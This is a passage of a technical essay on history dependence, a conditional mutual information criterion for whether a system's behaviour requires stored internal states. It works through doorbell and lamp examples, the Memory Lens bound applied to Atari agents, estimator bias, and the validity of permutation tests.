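# Mutual information as a criterion for whether a system's behaviour requires internal states

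## Inputs, outputs, internal states and mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon defined it in the 1940s to study communication, and researchers have since applied it to systems of all kinds to ask whether inputs and outputs alone can show that a system retains information from one moment to the next. If a system's current behaviour depends on earlier inputs in a way that its present input does not account for, then something in the system must have carried information about those earlier inputs forward. Researchers working on artificial agents have turned this reasoning into a formal test. Consciousness researchers reason similarly, but informally, when they distinguish reflexes from behaviour that the present stimulus does not explain.

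Suppose an observer has a record of button presses and results for two devices but cannot open either one. The first is a doorbell that sounds while someone presses its button. The second is a lamp with a push switch, and each press turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The observer can predict the doorbell's sound from the present press, and nothing earlier in the record improves the prediction. The present press alone doesn't predict whether the lamp will be on or off, but counting the earlier presses as well makes the lamp perfectly predictable. The observer can conclude that something inside the lamp (in fact the position of a latch) differs according to whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. The doorbell's record can be explained without an internal state, but the bell could still contain a counter that never affects the sound.

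### What counts as an internal state

An input is a place where an experimenter can force changes that affect a system's behaviour, and an output is where the experimenter observes the result. These definitions roughly follow W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which adds that a living organism's input includes every variable whose change directly affects the organism. In this section, X_t denotes the input at time t, A_t denotes the output at time t, and H_t denotes the history, meaning all inputs and outputs before t.

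An internal state, M_t, is whatever a system carries from one moment to the next that can affect its later outputs. The output of a reactive system depends only on its present input and on fresh noise, which is randomness generated at each moment independently of the past. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (Fox and Tishby, 2015) draws this distinction for agents, defined as anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A reactive agent bases its actions only on its most recent observation, while a retentive agent can base them on a memory state. At each step, the retentive agent combines its old memory state with the new observation to form a new memory state, then chooses its action based on the new state. The memory state thus comes to summarise the whole observable history.

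A reactive system can have internal activity. When the doorbell rings, current flows through its coil and a hammer moves. A far more elaborate device could do a lot of processing between input and output and still be reactive, provided that none of this activity lasted long enough to influence the next output.

Whether a system counts as reactive depends on the length of the time step the observer uses. A forum post on memoryless agents, *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, originally used a light bulb as its example. A reader objected that an incandescent bulb has a memory in the temperature of its filament, which affects both its light and its electrical resistance. The post now uses an LED. The doorbell's hammer also trembles for a fraction of a second after the visitor lets go, so the bell is reactive over time steps of about a second but not over time steps of a millisecond.

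The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Ashby described a calculator that will produce a 1 or a 2 depending on how a magnetic tape is magnetised, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes ago. An observer who can read the tape can predict the result from its present condition, while one who cannot must go back to the switch and will say that the machine has memory. Ashby concluded that memory is "not a wholly objective property" of a system but a relation between the system and an observer.

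That seems right about the word, but it damages the test less than it sounds. The two observers agree that something is different now because of what the operator did then, and disagree only over whether to count it as part of the machine. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Memory*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, treats memory as an observer's construct, and grounds the construct in the claim that past events can influence later ones only through physical traces. The tape's magnetisation is an internal state if the boundary encloses the tape, and one more present input if it doesn't. Fox and Tishby formalise the second case by turning a retentive agent into a reactive one, which puts its memory in external storage and observes it again at the next step. So we can say whether a system's behaviour requires an internal state only after fixing the boundary and the length of a moment.

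### Measuring dependence in bits

A doorbell and a lamp are wired to the same button, and the lamp starts off. At moment 1, and again at moment 2, someone tosses a fair coin and presses the button if it lands heads. The four possible outcomes of the two tosses are equally likely.

| Press at moment 1 | Press at moment 2 | Doorbell at moment 2 | Lamp at moment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | silent | off |
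| no | yes | sounds | on |
| yes | no | silent | on |
| yes | yes | sounds | off |

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before learning its value. If the variable takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The bell sounds in two of the four cases, and the lamp is on in two of the four, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. A bell that always sounded would have an entropy of zero.

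The mutual information between two variables, I(A; B), is the entropy of A minus the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. It is symmetric in A and B, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. In the bell example, knowing whether there is a press at the present moment, moment 2, removes all uncertainty about the bell, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Knowing whether there was a press at moment 1 leaves the bell as uncertain as before, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

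In the two rows with a press at moment 2, the lamp is on in one and off in the other. The rows without a press split in the same way, so the present press gives 0 bits of information about the lamp. A similar count shows that the earlier press alone also gives 0 bits, but the two presses together determine whether the lamp is on.

Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), shows this. It is the mutual information between A and B when C is already known, calculated separately for each value of C and then averaged, with each value weighted by its probability. Among the rows with no press at moment 2, the lamp is on exactly when there was a press at moment 1, and among the rows with a press at moment 2, it is off exactly when there was a press at moment 1. In both groups, knowing whether there was an earlier press removes the full bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so the conditional mutual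 information between the lamp and the earlier press, given the present press, is 1 bit. For the bell it is 0, because within each group the bell does the same thing whatever happened before.

Noise can reduce the figure. If a loose contact leaves the lamp in the wrong condition at moment 2 one time in ten, someone who knows both presses can predict the lamp with 90% confidence. That leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the earlier press adds about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. For a doorbell that fails at one press in ten, the figure is still 0 because the failures are unrelated to earlier presses, so erratic behaviour alone does not show that a device has a memory.

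### Two readings of the criterion

A system's behaviour requires an internal state if the system's past gives information about its present output that its present input does not already give. The proof is short and needs a few assumptions about what can influence what. People who speak loosely of "mutual information between past inputs and present outputs" may mean either of two quantities, which can differ greatly.

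The plain reading is the mutual information between past inputs and the present output, I(A_t; X_1, …, X_{t−1}), which ignores the present input. The conditional reading, here called history dependence, is the mutual information between the whole past and the present output, given the present input, I(A_t; H_t | X_t). Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) proposed history dependence in *Memory Lens* for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and reward. Their history contains past observations, actions and rewards. If history dependence is zero at every time, the agent's action depends only on its latest observation; if it is ever above zero, every implementation of the agent must use some form of memory. They list the information that the present observation gives about the action, I(A_t; X_t), separately because using it takes no memory.

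With coin-tossed presses, the plain reading gives 0 bits for both the bell and the lamp, so it misses the latch. If the visitor instead repeats at moment 2 whatever they did at moment 1, only the top and bottom rows of the table occur. The earlier press then predicts the bell perfectly, and the plain reading gives 1 bit for a device that stores nothing. The lamp ends up off in both rows, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the plain reading gives 0 bits. The plain reading ranks the two devices in the wrong order because it picks up regularity in the visitor's behaviour.

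History dependence is correctly 0 for the bell, because the earlier press adds no information once the present press is known. But it is also 0 for the lamp. Under the repeating visitor, the lamp never receives the same present press after two different pasts, so the record cannot show the effect of the latch. A positive value is therefore much more informative than a zero, which covers only the situations that arose.

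The conditional reading also differs in counting past outputs as part of the past. For example, a lamp might turn red or green at random when someone first plugs it in and keep that colour from then on. Past inputs give no information about the colour, so a test restricted to inputs would find no dependence on the past, even if it took the present input into account. But the colour a minute ago gives 1 bit about the colour now, which shows that the lamp carries something forward.

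### Why the question arose

For several decades of the twentieth century, many psychologists tried to explain behaviour without inner states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, one of the main forms of behaviourism held that this can be done without ultimate reference to internal processes, because the sources of behaviour are in the environment. John Watson wanted psychology to predict the reaction from the stimulus and infer the stimulus from the reaction. If "stimulus" means the present stimulus, his programme treats an animal as a reactive system.

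B. F. Skinner's version was harder to refute because he made behaviour depend on an animal's whole history of reward as well as its present surroundings. His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract, *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, he uses the example of thirst. Advice to get an animal to drink by making it thirsty is useless until someone explains how to make it thirsty, and that explanation will be about the animal's circumstances. He argued that if circumstances determine the inner condition by some law, and the inner condition determines the behaviour, then a psychologist can relate circumstances to behaviour directly.

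History dependence is compatible with this view, because it is a relation between past circumstances and present behaviour, which is what Skinner wanted psychology to find. It implies that a middle link exists between them, and Skinner accepted this, later writing that the organism "is not empty". Whether psychologists must describe that link to explain behaviour is a separate question, and behaviourism lost most of its following over it. Critics argued that an animal's behaviour depends on how it represents its history, not on the history alone. Finding positive mutual information does not settle that argument.

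The economist and artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon gave a different reason for caution in *The Psychology of Thinking* (1981), which describes an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant angles across a steep slope and detours round a pebble, so its path looks irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributed the irregularity to the beach. Another small creature with the same home might follow much the same path, and so might a machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round obstacles it cannot cross. He proposed the empirical hypothesis that the ant is quite simple as a behaving system, then extended it to human beings.

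Dann and colleagues open with this ant, and conditioning on the present input is one way to heed Simon's warning. If the pebble in front of the ant accounts for its turn, the turn adds nothing to history dependence, however complicated the path looks. But Simon also allowed his ant a general sense of where home lies, which can produce history dependence. Unless something at the ant's present position indicates the direction of home, an ant that resumes its homeward course after a detour has carried the direction with it. The test would detect this where the ant walks straight, not where its path is intricate. Simon qualified his view when he turned to people, preferring to count the information stored in human memory more as part of the environment to which a thinker adapts than as part of the thinker. Drawing the boundary there places outside the person much of what a test of history dependence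 would otherwise credit to them, as with the magnetic tape.

Doctors have to distinguish patients with severe brain injuries who are awake but show no sign of awareness from those who retain some awareness of themselves and their surroundings. According to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (Kanai, Chang and colleagues, 2019), clinicians look for intentional, deliberate behaviour, as opposed to reflexes triggered by the current sensory input alone. Kanai and colleagues propose that consciousness serves to make such non-reflexive behaviour possible, including delayed responses and actions that follow an internally generated plan. A response to a stimulus that has already gone is a case of history dependence, so the clinical contrast partly overlaps with the formal one. But the lamp with the push switch has a full bit of history dependence, and nobody considers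 it conscious, so if a delayed response is evidence of consciousness, it must be because of something more than dependence on the past.

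## Why dependence on the past requires a stored state

History dependence above zero is a statistical fact about a record of inputs and outputs. An observer can conclude from it that the system stores something only with assumptions about how the past can act on the present. Under those assumptions, the amount of history dependence also sets a minimum number of internal states.

### The premises

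The argument assumes that events before moment t can affect the output A_t only through traces that still exist at t. It also assumes that the observer has drawn the system's boundary so that every such trace either reaches the system from outside as part of X_t or lies inside it as part of M_t, the state the system carries into moment t. Finally, any noise that enters at t must be unrelated to the past. Under these conditions, someone who knows X_t and M_t learns nothing more about A_t from the history H_t, so I(A_t; H_t | X_t, M_t) = 0.

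In practice the boundary is the weak point, because an observer who leaves part of the real input out of X_t can find history dependence in a system that stores nothing. Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind*, did not take the claim about traces for granted. He discussed "mnemic phenomena", responses that, as far as anyone had observed, fall under causal laws only if the laws mention past events in the organism's life. Where a response to a stimulus varies with the organism's history and nobody can detect a relevant difference in its present structure, Russell proposed to speak of "mnemic causation", in which the immediate cause is a present event together with a past one.

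Russell saw no objection in principle to mnemic causation, in which part of the cause has ceased to exist. He thought the only good reason to reject it would be that science could explain all the facts without it, for example by the "engram", Richard Semon's term for a lasting change that experience leaves in an organism. Given the physiology of his day, Russell doubted that engrams simplified the account. According to Bernecker (2001), the two sides disagree about whether an unbroken series of events, each causing the next, must connect an experience with its later effects. People posit memory traces because they think it must, while on Russell's theory the experience acts directly across the gap in time.

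Mutual information cannot settle this dispute, because a lamp with a latch and a lamp governed by mnemic causation would produce exactly the same record. The criterion's causal premise therefore has to come from the rest of science, where it looks safe. Anyone can open the lamp and find the latch, and neuroscientists have found that learning changes the connections between neurons, which is the sort of explanation Russell said would count against him. But he was right that the premise is separate and that no amount of behavioural data can establish it.

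### From dependence to a number of states

Suppose a system has K possible internal states. Writing H( ) for entropy and H_t, as before, for the history, the premises give

I(A_t; H_t | X_t) ≤ I(M_t; H_t | X_t) ≤ H(M_t | X_t) ≤ log₂ K.

The left-hand inequality holds because the past can affect the output only through the state and the present input, and the observer already knows the input. The output therefore can't provide more information about the past than the state does. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) states for chains of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The two ends of such a chain share at most as much information as two neighbouring variables in the middle. For any fixed value of the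 present input, history, state and output form such a chain, so the inequality holds for each value and also on average over all values.

The inequality can be proved by counting the information that the state and the output together contain about the past, given the present input, in two orders. Counting the state first gives I(M_t; H_t | X_t), and the output then adds nothing, by the premises. Counting the output first gives I(A_t; H_t | X_t) plus whatever the state adds, which can't be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(A_t; H_t | X_t) ≤ I(M_t; H_t | X_t).

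The middle step holds because knowing the past can't remove more uncertainty about the state than there was. The two sides are equal if the past fixes the state exactly. They differ if, for example, the system still stores the result of an internal coin toss that has never affected its output. The last step holds because uncertainty among K alternatives is at most log₂ K, which occurs when all are equally likely, and knowing the present input cannot increase that uncertainty on average.

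A system with a single state can store log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so its history dependence must be zero. Any positive history dependence therefore implies at least two states, which is the criterion. A history dependence of I bits implies at least 2^I states, rounded up to a whole number.

If a device outputs the input it received one moment earlier, and its inputs are fair coin flips, the present flip gives no information about the output. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the previous flip removes all of it. History dependence is therefore 1 bit, so the device has at least two states. Two are also enough, one for heads and one for tails. A device with a history dependence of 2.3 bits would need at least five states, because four can hold only 2 bits and 2^2.3 is about 4.9. The lamp with the loose contact, at 0.53 bits, still needs two states, since 2^0.53 is about 1.4 and the number of states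 must be whole. This is only a lower bound, because an output with two possible values never yields more than 1 bit, however much the system stores.

### Memory capacity and the Memory Lens theorem

Dann and colleagues divide history dependence according to how far back the information comes from. Let Z_k stand for everything that an observer records at moment k. The terms are

L₁ = I(A_t; Z_{t−1} | X_t),

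L₂ = I(A_t; Z_{t−2} | X_t, Z_{t−1}),

L₃ = I(A_t; Z_{t−3} | X_t, Z_{t−1}, Z_{t−2}),

and so on back to the first moment. (Their own symbol for these terms is M, which would clash with the internal state.) Each term is the information about the present action that one more step into the past adds to what the later steps already gave. The terms add up to the whole history dependence, I(A_t; H_t | X_t).

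For the one-step delay, L₁ is 1 bit and the other terms are zero. For a device that repeats the coin flip from two moments ago, L₁ is zero and L₂ is 1 bit. Whether the lamp with the push switch is on depends on every press since it was installed, but when a coin toss decides each press, L₁ is still 1 bit and all the other terms are zero. This is because Z_{t−1} includes whether the lamp was on a moment ago, which together with the present press determines whether it is on now. The terms therefore measure how far back in the record an observer needs to look, not how long the system has been holding the information.

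The theorem concerns memory capacity, C, the smallest number of internal states with which a given behaviour can be reproduced. Dann and colleagues define it using a memory function, a rule that takes the time step, the old memory state and the latest observation, action and reward, and returns one of K memory states. K states are enough for a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, if under some memory function the present observation and the stored state give the same probabilities for the next action as the present observation and the whole history do. C is the smallest such K. A reactive agent has C = 1 and the one-step delay has C = 2.

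Because the memory function receives the time step as an input, this definition measures an agent's memory of what has happened but not its memory of how much time has passed. For example, a beacon that flashes at every third time step has a memory capacity of 1, even though a real beacon would have to count to three.

The theorem implies that for every moment t in an episode of fixed length

L₁ + L₂ + … + L_{t−1} ≤ log C.

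In principle, one could calculate C exactly by trying every memory function, since there are finitely many. But trying each one requires checking whether conditional probabilities are equal, and Dann and colleagues judged that estimating these accurately enough would take infeasibly many samples for all but toy problems. The sum on the left is much easier to estimate.

Their proof works like the derivation above but can split the history at any earlier moment k. The memory state at k and everything recorded since then determine the current memory state. Events up to k can therefore affect the present action only through the state at k or through the later record. Once an observer knows the later record, the earlier events can give no more information about the action than the logarithm of the number of states available at k. Setting k to the moment just before t gives the sum.

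The full theorem also lets an observer restrict the calculation to chosen situations, as long as the observer can identify them from the history and the present observation, before the agent acts. This can tighten the bound considerably. For example, a device might receive a roll of an eight-sided die at each moment and usually display it, but display the previous roll whenever a red light is on. If the light is on at random one moment in ten, history dependence averages 0.3 bits, which implies at least two states. At the red-light moments alone, it is 3 bits, which implies at least eight.

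### The Atari experiment

In 2016, Dann and colleagues applied the method to deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. They trained policies for 50 million time steps on 49 Atari 2600 games. A trained policy picked an action at random one time in twenty and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Its input was the last four frames of the game, each an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image.

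The researchers treated the newest frame as the present input and the other three as the contents of a perfect memory. These agents therefore had a store, and the experiment measured how much of it each policy used.

They recorded 10,000 games for each policy, with up to 10,000 time steps per game, and pooled all the time steps into one sample. The bound still applies to the pooled figure because these policies followed the same rule at every step. If the rule had changed over time, past frames could have given information about the action by partly revealing the time step. For each game they estimated the information that the newest frame gave about the action, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the three earlier frames.

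Use of earlier frames differed sharply between games. This would be expected if some games can be played from a still picture while others depend on motion, since a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is going. But Dann and colleagues had no separate measurement of how much each network relied on earlier frames, so the experiment shows that the method produces different figures for different policies, not how accurate they are.

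Estimating L₄ would have been a simple check. These agents had no access to the fourth frame back, so L₄ must be zero for all 49 of them, and any positive estimate would be error. The published estimates stop at L₃. An experimenter could also change one old frame in the buffer and see whether the action changes. Dann and colleagues similarly suggest that future work manipulate an agent's observations and rewards instead of only watching it play.

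### Bias from limited samples

Mutual information cannot be observed directly, so Dann and colleagues wrote each term as sums and differences of four entropies and estimated each entropy by counting how often every value occurred. Plain counting underestimates entropy when samples are few, because rare values are missing from the data. To correct for this, they used a formula Peter Grassberger published in 2003, and found that alternatives gave very similar results.

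The underestimate is usually worst for the entropy that involves the most variables, and this entropy is subtracted in the calculation, so the estimated dependence tends to be too high. In an extreme case, an agent faces a blank screen and chooses left or right by coin toss at every moment. If the observer uses a long stretch of the agent's past moves as the history, every history in the record is different. Each one occurs with exactly one action, so the history seems to predict the action perfectly, and the estimate is near 1 bit although the true value is 0. Grassberger's correction doesn't help, because the two entropy terms that include the history contain the same counts and cancel.

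*Analysis of Conditional Randomisation and Permutation schemes* (Łazecka, Kołodziejek and Mielniczuk, 2022) gives a result that lets us calculate the bias in milder cases. Suppose the past adds no information about the action beyond the present input, and all combinations of a actions, h histories and x present inputs can occur. For a large number n of independent samples, 2n times the plain estimate then follows a chi-square distribution with (a − 1)(h − 1)x degrees of freedom. The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so the estimate averages (a − 1)(h − 1)x / (2n) nats when it should be zero. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

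With 4 actions, 10 histories, 100 present inputs and 40,000 samples, the upward bias is about 0.05 bits. The criterion is unusually sensitive to a small bias like this because its main conclusion depends only on whether the mutual information is above zero. Any positive value implies at least two states, so an observer who took the estimate at face value would conclude that a reactive agent has a memory.

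### What the significance test compared

Dann and colleagues used a test to guard against the bias. They kept the recorded frames and histories, replaced each final action with one drawn at random from the overall distribution of actions in that game, and estimated the dependence again. They did this 100 times and counted the use of memory as significant if the real estimate was at least as large as the 95th smallest of the 100 artificial ones.

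The artificial actions are independent of the past, as the test requires, but they are also independent of the present frame. The test therefore compares the real agent with one that ignores everything it observes, when it needs to rule out a reactive agent, whose actions may depend heavily on the present frame. Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, analyse the closely related procedure of shuffling one variable across a whole sample. Shuffling is exact for testing whether that variable is independent of everything else. It is generally invalid for testing whether the variable is independent of one thing given another, because it also destroys the variable's relationship with the thing being conditioned on, which the hypothesis allows.

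This can produce a false positive, as in the following example. Each game lasts two moments. In nine games out of ten, the first picture is always the same, the screen then goes blank, and the agent waits. In the rest, the first picture is new each time, the screen then flashes, and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to wait or jump. The agent's second action depends only on whether the screen goes blank or flashes, so the agent is reactive.

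In the games with a flash, each first picture occurs only once, so it appears to predict the coin toss perfectly. This gives an estimate of 1 bit in a tenth of the games, or 0.1 bits overall. The agent jumps in only 5% of all games, so the artificial actions are nearly always "wait". Their entropy is about 0.29 bits, and they give an estimate of about 0.03 bits. The estimate from the real actions easily exceeds those from the artificial ones, so the test wrongly indicates that the agent has a memory.

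The test can also miss a real memory. Suppose two screens are equally common and call for opposite actions. An agent takes the action the screen calls for 95% of the time, and its past determines exactly when it takes the other one. Its history dependence is about 0.29 bits. The artificial actions are an even mixture of the two, so if no history occurs twice, they give an estimate of about 1 bit. Because this is higher than the agent's 0.29 bits, the test doesn't detect the memory.

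It is hard to say which error was more common in the Atari results. The policies chose at random only one time in twenty, so the artificial actions were probably much more erratic than the real ones, which would tend to hide memory more than produce false signs of it. Either way, a policy may have used earlier frames even in a game without a significant value, and the 95% threshold doesn't carry its usual guarantee for the games that passed.

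### Testing against a reactive policy

A valid test needs artificial data in which actions keep their relationship to the present frame but lose any further relationship to the past. Shuffling actions only among moments with the same present frame produces such data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that among cases sharing the same value of the conditioning variable, the hypothesis implies ordinary independence, so ordinary shuffling is valid. In the flash example, shuffling the coin tosses among the flashing screens again gives 0.1 bits, the same as the real data, so the test no longer gives a false positive.

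Łazecka and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound for samples of any size. The experimenter counts how many shuffled datasets give a value at least as high as the real one, adds one, and divides by the number of shuffles plus one. If the agent is reactive, the probability that the result is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The proof covers any statistic, so the experimenter doesn't have to use an entropy estimate. The disobedient agent's histories never repeat, so shuffling within each screen always leaves a count-based estimate at 0.29 bits, and a test based on counts can't detect the agent's memory. A statistic that measures how well a trained model predicts the action from similar histories could detect it.

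The test therefore needs present frames to repeat, even though histories need not. A frame from the middle of an Atari game may occur only once in the record, which leaves nothing to shuffle it with. The later terms are even harder to test, since a test of L₂ must match both the present frame and everything recorded at the previous moment. A cleverer test can't avoid this problem. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) sets an upper limit on the power of any valid test when the conditioning variable rarely takes the same value twice. Ai and Niu cite a starker theorem, published by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters in 2020. A test that keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every possible case of conditional independence detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time. The theorem concerns continuous variables, but an experimenter whose images never recur faces much the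 same problem.

Solving this problem requires an assumption about the agent. If its choices change only gradually between similar frames, an experimenter could group frames that are similar instead of identical. But if the groups are too coarse, a reactive agent fails the test. Suppose the agent moves left whenever the ball is left of the paddle, and a group contains some frames where the ball is on the left and some where it isn't. The previous frame then helps to predict the move because it helps to show where the ball is now.

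Alternatively, the experimenter could train a model to predict the action from the present frame alone and draw the artificial actions from it. This simulates a reactive agent directly. In numerical experiments by Łazecka and colleagues, this method performed about as well as shuffling within groups when given the true probabilities. Ai and Niu note that when the probabilities are estimated, the guarantee depends on the model or holds only for large samples.

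Ai and Niu offer a third remedy that keeps the shuffling across the whole sample but changes the statistic. They multiply a quantity based on the shuffled variable by the error left over after predicting the other variable, average the products, and divide by the estimated standard deviation of that average. They do this division separately for the real data and each shuffled dataset. Under conditions that differ between versions of the test, the real and shuffled values then follow the same distribution in large samples, even though the shuffling breaks the link with the conditioning variable. Their result covers statistics of this form, not estimates of mutual information. An experimenter could use such a test to decide whether an agent depends on its past, and estimate the number of bits separately.

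The number of samples needed depends on how many values each variable can take. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, study how many are needed to distinguish a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least ε, with a two-thirds chance of being right. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound grows by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 when the number of possible present inputs doubles, and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when ε halves. They conjecture that no test can do better, and have proved it for part of the range. Their method also needs repeated values of the conditioning variable to simulate data that lack the dependence.

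All these guarantees assume independent samples, but successive moments of a game are not independent. Taking one moment from each of the 10,000 recorded games would fix that but discard nearly all the data.

### Newer estimators

Since 2016, researchers have largely moved from counting values to training neural networks to estimate mutual information in data such as images. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) still calculates mutual information as one entropy minus another. It estimates both with normalizing flows, networks that learn a probability distribution by transforming a simple one, and reports a better balance between bias and variance on standard benchmarks. A flow can generalise from one image to a similar one, so it doesn't need the same image to appear repeatedly in the data.

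*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives three conditions for trusting such estimators: the dependence must involve only a few underlying quantities, the network must be flexible enough to capture it, and there must be enough data to resolve it. In one example, about 10,000 samples were enough for images of 784 pixels. An Atari frame has 7,056 pixels, but the first condition may well hold if an agent's choice depends on little more than the positions of a ball and a paddle. The paper still recommends "careful diagnostics and a measure of skepticism" for any estimate of this kind.

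The benchmark by Foresti and colleagues compared three families of estimators on distributions whose true mutual information is known, and none was best in every case. When the data had few dimensions, methods based on distances between neighbouring data points were more accurate than variational methods, which train a network to tell real pairs of values from randomly matched ones. The variational methods could not measure large amounts of information, but when the true amount was small they stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples. Generative methods, which model the distributions themselves, performed best with many dimensions and large amounts of information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate the information when they had too little data.

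These results favour the variational estimators for measuring history dependence. An agent with four actions can show at most 2 bits of it, so the amounts are small, and overestimating them can make the agent appear to have a memory it lacks. But these estimators measure ordinary mutual information, and the criterion needs conditional mutual information. One can calculate this by taking the information that past and present together give about the action and subtracting the information that the present gives alone. Both estimates have errors, and underestimating the information from the present alone makes the difference too high.

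Because of that asymmetry, an experimenter can safely replace the history with a short summary, but not the present frame. By the data processing inequality, summarising the history cannot increase the true history dependence, so the lower bound on the number of states remains valid. If a summary of the present frame omits something that the agent responds to and the past helps to predict, the response will look like memory.

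## When the measured dependence misleads

A longer record reduces sampling error, but an observer who knew every probability exactly could still draw the wrong conclusion from mutual information. Its value depends on which variables the observer compares, how they divide up time, where they draw the system's boundary, and which inputs occurred.

### Correlated inputs and the exclusive-or

A device copies its present input, 0 or 1, and stores nothing. Both values are equally common, and the input repeats its previous value with probability 0.9. Someone who knows only the previous input can predict the output with 90% confidence, so the previous input and the output share about 0.53 bits, as in the example of the lamp with the loose contact. The input from two moments ago still shares about 0.32 bits with the output, and the figure keeps shrinking for earlier inputs, much as it would for a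 device with a fading memory. But an observer who knows the present input already knows the output, so history dependence is 0.

*On active information storage in input-driven systems* (Obst, Boedecker and colleagues, 2013) works through the same error with an input that repeats with probability 0.7. Active information storage is the mutual information between a system's past and its next step, and researchers developed it for systems without inputs. By this measure, a unit that only forwards its input appears to store about 0.1 bits. Conditioning on the present input reduces the figure to 0.

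Conditioning on the present input only works if the observer has recorded it correctly. Suppose the record is wrong at random one time in ten, while the copier responds to the real input, which again repeats with probability 0.9. The copier's previous output then helps the observer infer the real present input, and so predict the present output. The observer therefore measures a history dependence of about 0.21 bits, even though the copier has no memory.

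The opposite error occurs with a device that outputs the exclusive-or of its present and previous inputs, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The device has to store the previous input to compute this. Yet if the inputs are fair coin flips, the mutual information between the previous input and the output is 0 bits, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way the previous flip landed. Conditional on the present input, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the previous input then determines the output.

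This is a case of synergy, which is information that two variables give only together. Redundant information is available from either variable alone, and unique information from only one of them. Obst and colleagues took these terms from a framework called partial information decomposition. The plain mutual information between past and output contains the past's unique information and whatever is redundant with the present input. Conditioning on the present input removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. The plain figure is wrong about both devices because the copier's 0.53 bits are all redundant and the exclusive-or device's 1 bit is all synergistic. Theorists still disagree about how to define the separate parts, but this doesn't affect history dependence, because its unique and synergistic parts add up to the same total under any of the definitions.

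Obst and colleagues also suggested that the uncorrected measure would approach the right values if it used longer histories, but it does not in either of their own examples. The forwarding unit's last output contains all the information the past can provide about the next input, so adding older outputs leaves the measure at about 0.1 bits. Their other example is a unit that outputs the exclusive-or of its input and its own last output. When its inputs are fair coin flips, its outputs are also indistinguishable from fair coin flips. Past outputs then don't help to predict the next one, however many are used, so the measure stays at 0 even though the unit stores 1 bit.

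Conditioning on the present input corrects both figures, but the corrected measure still counts only past outputs as history. It would miss the device that combines its present and previous inputs. Unless the record goes back to the first input, that device's past outputs give no information about its previous input, so they don't help predict the next output even when the observer knows the present input. To detect this device's dependence on its past, the history has to include past inputs as well.

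### States that past inputs do not reveal

Some internal states don't come from inputs, such as the stored colour of the lamp that turns red or green at random when someone first plugs it in. The lamp's past outputs reveal this colour, but only across many lamps. In the record of a single lamp that has always been green, there is no uncertainty about the colour, so the mutual information is 0. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that one must in general evaluate the mutual information between a process's past and future over multiple realisations, meaning separate runs of the same process.

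A clock is similar. Suppose a beacon flashes at every third time step, whatever its inputs, and an observer starts watching at a random point in the cycle. The chance of a flash at any given step is one in three, so the uncertainty is about 0.92 bits. The last two outputs remove all of this uncertainty, and past inputs remove none. But if every recording starts at the same point in the cycle and the observer analyses each time step separately, a flash is either certain or impossible at each step, and the mutual information is 0. The observer's count of the steps already predicts each flash, so the measure doesn't detect the beacon's own count. Dann and colleagues' definition of memory capacity has the same effect, which is reasonable only for an agent with access to an outside clock.

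*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes artificial agents that learned to do something like this. Each agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to repeatedly mark a fixed interval of two, three, four or five steps. At each frame, it could move on, or mark an interval and move on. Unless the frame shows the count, an observer needs the agent's past actions to predict the next mark. In another version of the task, a red frame signalled when to start. If the red frame comes at a different point in each run, past inputs also help predict the marks, which depend on how long ago it appeared.

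Past outputs cannot reveal a state that has not yet affected any output. For example, a door keypad might refuse even the correct code after three wrong codes in a row. If nobody ever enters three wrong codes in a row, its record matches that of a keypad without this feature. Or a device might toss a coin when switched on, store the result, and display it only once, an hour later. Nothing earlier in the record helps to predict the result.

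| Internal state | Information from past inputs alone | Information from past inputs and outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour that each lamp chooses at random, across many lamps | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position in the beacon's cycle, from a random starting point | 0 bits | about 0.92 bits |
| Coin toss that the device stores and displays once | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Keypad lockout that nobody triggers | 0 bits | 0 bits |

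The two zeros in the last column mean different things. A device that tossed its coin at the last moment would behave exactly like the one that tossed it an hour earlier, so the behaviour doesn't require a stored toss. The keypad's behaviour does require a count of wrong codes, but the record doesn't include the situation that would show this.

### The length of a time step

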